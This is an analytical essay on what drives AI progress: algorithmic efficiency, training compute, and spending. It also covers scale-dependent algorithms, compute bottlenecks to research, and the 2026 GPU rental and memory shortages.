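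The best models of each period also improved by 0.297 a year beyond what their extra compute explained. Matching that gain with compute alone would take *e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year.

Small differences in the effect of compute change the estimated annual gain a lot, because that effect appears in an exponent. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold annual gain, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a 20-fold one. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Tracking the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest scores gives a central estimate of ninefold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

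These test scores also reflect the training that developers do after pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from general text. This later training teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems, and the 2024 study left out such improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two estimates for all methods together: 3.5-fold a year, from Whitfill and two co-authors, and tenfold a year, from Anson Ho of Epoch AI.

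Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is now a very modest target, so this rate may not hold for the largest models.

People who use AI see this progress as falling prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. From April 2024 to November 2025, the lowest cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

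Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or when sellers accept lower profits. To reduce the effect of profits, the team looked separately at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices close to cost. It then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year. This matches the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but it concerns the compute needed to run a model, which developers can reduce by spending more on training.

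The cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period, because the models were bigger and produced more tokens while reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that higher spending per test accounted for roughly half of the improvement over time in scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Source | What stays fixed | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
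| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction error on text | About threefold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Score across 38 tests | Sixfold (range 1 to 50) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's prediction error | 2.5-fold |
| Two estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues | Capability, counting all methods | 3.5-fold and tenfold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score, counting compute for running the model | About threefold |

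### How fast training compute has grown

Training compute is easier to estimate than algorithmic efficiency, but its estimated growth rate still depends on which systems are included. An OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Hernandez and Brown's early growth accounting took its figure of a 300,000-fold increase from that analysis. Sevilla and colleagues used 98 systems from 2010 to 2022 and found a doubling time of 5.6 months, or 4.4-fold growth a year. The very largest systems formed a separate group whose compute doubled only about every ten months, but there were fewer than 20 of them, so the difference could be noise.

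Later data have stayed close to the longer trend. In 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year for all notable models, and also for the largest models, language models and the models of leading companies. In a July 2026 summary, it estimated that compute for the largest language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from 4 to 6.

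Few developers now publish the figures needed for such estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary was still Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a billion times the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP used to train AlexNet in 2012, which means training compute grew about fivefold a year. No comparable published data show whether that pace has continued.

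Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The compute used in training runs can grow faster only if the runs last longer or use a larger share of that capacity.

### Before 2010, budgets hardly grew

Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used to train milestone systems doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. The doubling time falls to 19.6 months if the period extends to 2011. At a doubling time of 20 months, training compute grows tenfold in 5.5 years, almost the same as the 5.3 years Nordhaus found for compute per dollar. The inflation-adjusted cost of training a milestone system therefore hardly changed.

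Because the sample is small, budgets may have changed somewhat. The confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 17 to 29 months. A doubling time of 17 months would mean that spending per system grew about 6% a year, and one of 29 months would mean that it fell about 14% a year. Even 6% a year is far slower than the budget growth that came later.

None of the estimates of algorithmic progress above covers neural networks before 2012, so a full breakdown for that period isn't possible. Other kinds of software offer a rough comparison. Grace found that in several fields, including chess and physics simulation, gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware. If that also held for neural networks, and budgets were flat, algorithms accounted for a third to a half of the growth in effective compute.

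Ho and colleagues describe a test that compared software and hardware progress for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better software had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

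### Since 2010, budgets have grown fastest

Since 2010, training compute has grown roughly 4.5-fold a year, compute per dollar 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Dividing 4.5 by 1.4 gives about 3.2, so spending on each training run also grew about 3.2-fold a year, as developers used more chips or more expensive ones and ran them for longer.

These factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the total:

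| Source of growth | Factor per year | Base-ten logarithm | Share | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 0.146 | 13% | 29 |
| Larger budgets and longer runs | 3.2 | 0.507 | 45% | 118,000 |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 0.477 | 42% | 59,000 |
| Effective compute | 13.5 | 1.130 | 100% | 200 billion |

Part of the growth attributed to bigger budgets came from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, the same rate at which chips have become cheaper. At that rate, longer runs supply 13% of the growth in effective compute, leaving 32% for spending on more chips or more expensive ones. The same page attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs, but a 1.4-fold annual increase would explain only about a fifth.

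Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. Another Epoch AI analysis divides the growth among the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip. The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth in the ten largest models and 48% in the five largest. If a new chip is twice as fast but costs twice as much, this kind of split counts it as better hardware, while the table above counts it as a bigger budget because a dollar buys no more computation.

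### How the shares move

Direct estimates of spending give budgets a smaller share. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). They spread the price of the equipment over its working life and charged each run for the part it used.

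If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and its cost grew 2.4-fold, each dollar bought about 1.9 times as much computation as the year before. Shorter number formats could explain why this is faster than 1.4. The tenfold gain from 16-bit tensor cores, spread over eight years, is a factor of 1.33 a year, and multiplying that by 1.4 gives about 1.9. The close match is partly luck, because given the confidence interval for costs, computation per dollar could have grown anywhere from 1.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year.

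The next table changes one assumption at a time. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Assumption | Cheaper chips | Budgets and longer runs | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 13% | 45% | 42% |
| Algorithms improve 1.13-fold a year (Whitfill's first pass) | 21% | 72% | 8% |
| Algorithms improve 1.7-fold (AlexNet's accuracy) | 17% | 57% | 26% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold (GPT-2's prediction error) | 14% | 48% | 38% |
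| Algorithms improve sixfold (score across 38 tests) | 10% | 35% | 54% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold (highest estimate for all methods) | 9% | 31% | 60% |
| Compute per dollar grows 1.9-fold (from Cottier and colleagues) | 24% | 34% | 42% |
| Training compute grows 3.3-fold (as fast as the supply of chips) | 15% | 37% | 48% |

The share from better algorithms is the most uncertain, ranging from 8% to 60%. Cheaper chips contribute less than a quarter in every row, and they have the smallest share in all but the row based on Whitfill's first pass.

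These are shares of effective compute, which can be quite different from shares of the improvement in performance. Ho and colleagues estimated the performance shares with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The method adds the improvements in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. This deals with the problem in computer chess, where hardware's share depended on whether the better program or the better machine was added first.

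By this method, larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the gains in predicting text, and algorithms for 5–40%. The share from algorithms shrank over time, from 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM to 11% of the improvement between that LSTM and OpenAI's GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. They think the share more likely fell because spending on compute sped up.

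### Why these shares are not causes

The three factors may have depended on one another, although the accounting treats them as if each could have grown alone. Developers use most of their research compute to look for better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training. When an experiment leads to a better method, the gain appears under algorithms, although chips and money helped to produce it.

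Cunningham and colleagues point out that estimates of algorithmic progress in AI can include anything that training compute fails to explain. These estimates usually work like a common measure of a country's technological progress, in which economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital from economic growth and treat whatever is left as progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers found methods suited to large training runs because developers were planning such runs.

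Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used different inputs and reached a very different result. They explained AI research output using the number of researchers and the total stock of computing power in the US economy. That stock doubled about every two years, almost entirely because computation became cheaper.

Douglas and Verstyuk estimate that a 1% increase in computing power raises research output by about 0.2%, based on research organisations spending roughly 80% of the value they create on pay. If computing power doubles every two years, output would then double every ten years, which is how fast AI papers and patents grew. In these accounts, cheaper computers are a main driver of progress. But Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI's share of all computing stayed constant, which they accept is doubtful for recent years. Nvidia's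 revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

Better algorithms can also justify spending more. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cuts the compute needed about 7-fold compared with earlier designs, which is equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. They add that this may understate its importance if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute. The accounting would then attribute growth to bigger budgets even though a new algorithm had made the extra spending worthwhile.

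Cheaper chips probably had a similar effect on budgets. On the assumptions behind AlexNet's $10 cost (30% of peak speed and a three-year life), training Grok 4 on H100s at $30,000 each would use up about $500 million worth of chips. The billionfold growth in compute would then be about a 50-million-fold increase in spending multiplied by a 20-fold increase in compute per dollar. On a log scale, cheaper chips account for only 14% of that growth. But at AlexNet's cost per FLOP, Grok 4's run would have cost about $10 billion, and xAI would probably have trained a much smaller model.

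AlexNet depended on decades of falling computing prices. Based on Nordhaus's growth rates, its training run would have cost about $5 billion in 1975. An accounting that starts in 2010 leaves out what cheaper chips contributed before then.

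## Do better algorithms depend on more compute?

Most of the measured algorithmic progress in language models depends on more compute. By one reconstruction, two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run account for 88% of the gain up to 2023, measured on a log scale. Finding new methods takes compute too, though many published ones needed surprisingly little. It is much less clear what would happen if compute stopped growing, since researchers may have found methods for large training runs only because they were planning them.

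### Savings that change with scale

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old one. Most estimates treat it as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team based mostly at MIT, makes it a function of compute, *f*(*C*), defined so that

old method with *C* FLOP = new method with *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) FLOP

where the equals sign means equal performance. If *f*(*C*) is 3 for every *C*, the new method saves two-thirds of the compute in any run. If *f*(*C*) is 8 for a small run and 80 for a large one, the improvement is scale-dependent, and no single number describes it.

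For small runs *f*(*C*) can even fall below 1, meaning the new method makes small models worse. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) saw something like this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* when they trained small GPT-style models of two sizes. The methods they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, while those they expected to need scale hurt the smaller models and had little net effect on the larger ones.

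### Testing one change at a time

The MIT team started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes turned out to be worth little:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
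| AdamW, which adjusts the size of the corrections for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer rule for computing neurons' outputs (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for shrinking the corrections during training | Under 1.05 |

The gains also overlap. Multiplying all the separate gains together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, predicts that the modern model needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made since 2017, the separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33. Comparing individual training curves instead of fitted trends would raise the measured gain to 2.7.

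The team explains this by analogy with cars. A Model T engine may perform worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because nothing else in the modern car was built for it. Similarly, removing one modern component from a modern transformer could make that component seem more valuable than it is.

Some improvements are hard to test in small models, so the team took estimates from other studies: about twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, up to threefold for better training text and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total gain at small scale is only about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold is 290 times as large.

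### The transformer's growing lead

To look for the missing gains, the team trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

loss = 1.9 + *A* ÷ *C*^α

The 1.9 is the error that remains however good the model is, because text is not perfectly predictable. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

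The small difference between the exponents compounds as compute grows. Tenfold more compute divides the transformer's avoidable error by 1.24. An LSTM needs 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24 times, more compute for the same reduction. So every time the transformer's compute grows tenfold, its lead over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a lead of about 77-fold. These figures count only FLOP, so they exclude the benefit of the transformer's better fit with GPUs.

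The original transformer paper provides a rough check on the 77-fold estimate. In it, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well at translation as an earlier system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. From this and a similar comparison, Sanderson and colleagues estimated a gain of 20- to 50-fold, which is lower but not drastically so.

By contrast, the component changes made since 2017 help about equally at every size tested. A transformer with 2017-style parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. Evidence from much larger models is consistent with this. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured the length of software tasks that models could complete, based on how long a person would need. Within both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 transformer families, task length grew with training compute at about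 the same rate, even though the two developers used different training methods.

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide a fixed amount of compute between more parameters and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. For a hundredfold increase, that meant about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold. The earlier advice came partly from experiments that were too small, and following it became less efficient as training runs grew.

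The team put these pieces together for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain in 2023 | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the component changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes might produce only about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law alone gives a 32-fold gain in ten years, so anyone training models that small would have gained more from hardware than from algorithms.

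### Progress compared with what?

Suppose a developer settles on one design, a mixture-of-experts transformer, and only trains a bigger copy of it each year. The developer's algorithmic efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, which falls further behind as the models get bigger, but stays at twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the first might conclude that researchers were inventing something every year, when the developer had only trained the same design with more compute.

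This makes it hard to give algorithms a fixed share of AI progress. On a log scale, the 20-fold gain available at 10¹⁶ FLOP is 37% of the 3,360-fold gain available in 2023. The other 63% required both the new methods and the larger runs, just as part of the improvement in computer chess required both the new program and the new machine. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency credits that 63% to algorithms, but one could just as well credit it to compute.

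### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments used very little compute. The largest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. If the true gap between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes account for the larger share of the gain throughout that range, so the claim that they dominate is more reliable than the 3,360-fold estimate of the total.

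The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The rebalancing gain comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that developers had been following the 2020 advice, which is unknown for many models.

A 6.5-fold gap remains between 3,360 and 22,000. Better text and better tokens could account for about fivefold of it, but the team left them out of the total because the estimates were so uncertain. Whitfill's work on selection bias also suggests that 22,000 may be too high, so a closer match wouldn't prove much.

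Other evidence suggests that the paper understates the role of scale. It counts mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute, though their estimates conflict: 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. It also cites an opposite case, in which filtering out poor training text helps small runs but seems to become useless, or worse, with enough compute.

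All of this concerns pretraining. Much of the recent improvement in AI came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method can't improve a model that never succeeds, so it probably works better in larger models. Forethought thinks so too, but knows of no experiment that measures how the gain changes with compute.

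### Did researchers find what they were looking for?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large runs, and use a deliberately extreme model to show what that could mean:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further, even to 1,000, adds nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling *T* to 20 raises the maximum capability from 100 to 400.

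Their other, more hopeful reading is that researchers found such methods *because* budgets were growing. Nobody has much reason to look for an algorithm that would help only with a million times more compute than anyone has, and nobody could test it. On this reading, if compute stopped growing, researchers would try to get more out of runs of a fixed size, and might do well at it. Economists call this kind of response to incentives directed technical change.

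The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which supports this. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from the LSTM explains none of the fall. The MIT team's estimates for all later changes (component changes, mixture of experts, better text and rebalancing) multiply to a gain of only about 30-fold. Programmers have competed for years to train small GPT-2-like models as fast as possible, and they seem to have found savings that the MIT experiments never tested. The comparison is loose, because the 700-fold figure measures training time and may partly reflect fuller use of the chips. Still, it is evidence against the idea that small runs have little left to gain.

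### How much compute does discovery take?

Compute could also limit progress by limiting how many ideas researchers can try. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. Nine needed a negligible amount. Many of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Some, such as methods for spreading a model over hundreds of GPUs, still need a lot of hardware for a short time.

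The transformer itself took little compute to train. The training runs in the original paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a machine with eight GPUs. One H100 running at 30% of peak speed could now do that in about 37 hours, for roughly $200 at November 2026 rental prices.

Algorithmic innovations are requiring more compute, though. Excluding those that needed a negligible amount, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware researchers used grew 2.1-fold. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year by Barnett's figure, so researchers were also spending more. Even so, capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or hardware speed at that of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations on the list.

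Barnett counts only what researchers published, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing of whether an idea holds up in large models. The count also gives the transformer the same weight as a minor tweak.

Companies' spending gives a very different impression. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, but also to generating training data and training models that were never released. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter.

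Like OpenAI, two Chinese developers spent only a minority of their R&D compute budgets on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock-market filings and found that final runs took about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because they keep the chips busier than experiments do.

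A good idea can cost $200 to test, but developers still spend billions, probably in part because most ideas fail. The MIT results suggest another reason. Gains overlap, so developers have to test changes in combination. Gains can also grow or vanish with scale, so a small test may mislead, and Kaplan and colleagues' advice on parameters and text was an expensive example of this.

More compute may also make good ideas easier to spot. Forethought argues that at today's scale even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a huge margin, so somebody would eventually have noticed the transformer's advantage.

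### If compute stopped growing

Whitfill and colleagues give the pessimistic answer in mathematical form. They assume that algorithmic efficiency *A* improves at a rate set by experimental compute *E*:

improvement per year ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. In the long run, *A* grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of *E*, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

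If experimental compute stops growing, efficiency still rises, but more and more slowly. For illustration, if β = 1 and efficiency had been tripling every year, it would rise 3.2-fold in the two years after the halt instead of ninefold, and 6.5-fold in five years instead of 243-fold.

The team applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the 2025 trend implied. This result depends on the assumption that compute is the only input to research, so extra researchers, human or artificial, wouldn't help.

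In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how four AI developers changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as compute got cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to staff when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing compute, but if it is near 0, they can't.

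The estimate was 2.6 using raw compute. It was about 0 using the number of experiments a developer could afford to run near the size of the largest models, because those experiments became more expensive as the models grew. So the answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough, which is uncertain when a method's benefits depend on scale.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and, for lack of anything better, assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

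Forethought argues that scale dependence has opposing implications for how much algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. Progress at a fixed level of compute has been slower than the headline rates imply. Using somewhat different figures from the revised MIT paper, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 13 months, rather than every 7, from 2017 to 2025 if compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that nearly all of that gain came from the transformer. But each new level of compute may also let researchers find methods they couldn't have found before. They could therefore keep looking for methods at today's level after growth stopped, though nobody knows how many remain to be found.

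If compute stopped growing, progress would most likely slow considerably but not stop. Savings like those on GPT-2 would continue for a while, but developers would no longer get automatic gains from running existing methods at larger scale, or be able to keep increasing the number of experiments they run.

Some of the missing evidence would be cheap to get. An LSTM run of 10²⁰ FLOP, hundreds of times larger than any in the MIT experiments, would cost about $500 on a rented H100 at 30% of peak throughput, or $1,500 at 10%. Finding good settings at each size is harder because it takes many runs. For current models, Ho and colleagues suggest in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measuring how much capability has improved at several fixed compute budgets. If it has improved more at the larger budgets, progress depends on scale.

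To study discovery, Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and see what they achieve. That would be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents in place of the staff. An even cheaper option they suggest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

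## What could stop compute from getting cheaper?

A shortage of chips can stop compute from getting cheaper for a few years at a time, as it did for many buyers in 2026. Rents for existing AI chips rose sharply that year because customers wanted more chips than factories could make, even though newer chips did more calculation per dollar of purchase price. Physical limits are more distant, and probably leave room for compute per dollar to grow a few hundredfold or more, which would take over a decade at recent rates. But chipmakers may not reach those limits, because two of their main recent methods, specialised circuits and shorter number formats, can add little more.

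### What a rented hour pays for

Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, put the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over a five-year life. Patel founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals from specialist GPU clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That money divides up roughly like this:

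| Part of the rent | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Making the chip | 0.17 |
| Nvidia's gross profit | 0.51 |
| Servers, networking, building, electricity, staff and finance | 0.72 |
| Left for the chip's owner | 1.34 |

The first two rows spread a $30,000 purchase price over five years and split it using Nvidia's latest gross margin of 74.8%, the share of revenue left after production costs. The margin on the H100 may have been different, and owners keep less if their chips sit idle. Even so, making the chip accounts for only about 6% of the rent. In January, when an H100 rented for just under $2, the owner's share was about $0.60, so on these assumptions the whole rise in rent since then went to owners.

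### Where the rental indexes disagree

Between January and late October, rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost slightly more to rent. Asianet Newsable reported these figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which took them from Ornn, a start-up that brokers GPU time.

The Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100 from the same data, probably because it mixes up two comparisons. Andreessen Horowitz also calculated how far rents exceeded the level they would have reached if chips lost value evenly over six years. Those gaps ranged from 9% to 143%, the same as the lowest and highest figures in the Russian report.

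According to that report, rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level, then recovered in the spring. In May, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that H100 rents had risen 63% in a month, based on Ornn's data. A rise of that size from the low point would put them about 26% above their January level.

A rival index from the firm Silicon Data shows a much smaller rise in rent for the newer chip, the B200. According to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), the index's H100 rent rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, while its B200 rent rose 10–20%, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Ornn's B200 figure more than doubled by October. The later date can't explain the whole gap, because Semafor had already reported in May that Blackwell rents had doubled since February.

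The indexes cover different sellers and handle their prices differently. Silicon Data (2025) adjusts its prices for the links between chips, the size of the cluster and its location. Prices also depend on the type of contract. Completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 in the same week that the median advertised price was $3.53. Amazon charged $5.97 for reserved blocks of time, up from $5.19 in August, according to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* Large AI developers may pay even more because they need security and thousands of chips in one place. Dwarkesh Patel's July 2026 essay, *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, cites reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell GPUs. That is about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the spot price.

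Some customers couldn't rent servers at any posted price. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes one who offered 100,000 yuan a month for an H100 server in September, 15% above the highest price in the region's index, but found none available.

Two exchanges plan to list futures based on the Ornn and Silicon Data indexes, which would let customers fix a price in advance. Regulators had not approved them by November, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, and US regulators have asked for public comment on compute futures. The indexes differ so much that one GPU-hour may not be interchangeable with another.

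### Why a three-year-old chip can gain value

If anyone could buy as many new chips as they liked, old ones would lose value quickly. Dylan Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising the price by 50–100%. An H100 that rented for $2 in 2024 should then rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because nobody would pay more for it than for the same work on a newer chip.

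Progress in algorithms can make compute more expensive for a while when new chips are sold out. Customers then compare the rent on an old chip with what they can earn from it, and better models raise those earnings. Patel's example is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-4, so an H100 can produce more tokens with it. Customers also value each token more because the model is better.

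When token prices fall, a chip can earn more only if it produces enough extra tokens to more than offset the lower price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, while customers renewing long rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)). After a 60% fall, a chip has to produce 2.5 times as many tokens to earn the same amount, and five times as many to earn double.

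Dwarkesh Patel takes the argument to its extreme by supposing that an H100 could do all the work of a software engineer. It might then rent for $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price in July. Patel doubts that millions of artificial engineers would drive down the price of engineering, because economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, but he admits that such a large and sudden increase in labour might be different. He also recalls the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who bet in 1980 that a basket of metals would become more expensive over ten years, and lost. Patel thinks chip supply responds to high prices much more slowly than metal supply does. That is true over two or three years, but prices can also drop when demand pauses, as chip rents did early in 2026.

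### Nvidia's margin and its rivals

Nvidia could make compute much cheaper by charging less. In the quarter to October 2026 it made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). If it had charged only enough to cover its costs, including research, the same products would have cost a third as much. That would have tripled compute per dollar, a one-time gain equal to a little under three years of growth at the recent 49% a year.

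Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% next quarter. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026) attributes the fall to the cost of memory chips. Nvidia has already raised its own prices in response and expects the margin to recover slightly in its next financial year.

Google's TPUs are the most serious competition to Nvidia's chips. The investment bank Evercore ISI expects Google to sell $75 billion worth of them to outside customers in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028, according to EconoTimes. By comparison, Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in a single quarter.

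Rivals also can't undercut Nvidia by much while they depend on the same manufacturer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google. Dylan Patel says that when Google asked for more chips in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026, because Nvidia had placed firm orders much earlier. Google already sells everything it can get made, so it has little reason to sell cheaply.

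### Memory

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three to four times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, which take about two years to complete, so Dylan Patel expects little new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. He estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the large technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

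Ordinary memory is too slow to be a good substitute for high-bandwidth memory. One stack of the latest high-bandwidth memory takes up 13 millimetres of the chip's edge and has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory taking up the same length of edge has 64 lines, each carrying up to 8 billion bits a second, for a total of 64 gigabytes a second. At a fortieth of the speed, the arithmetic circuits would spend most of their time waiting for data.

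The shortage has raised purchase prices as well as rents. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card launched at about $8,565 in March 2025 and cost $16,000 by August 2026, The New Indian Express reports. A buyer of that card now gets 46% less compute per dollar than at launch. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027.

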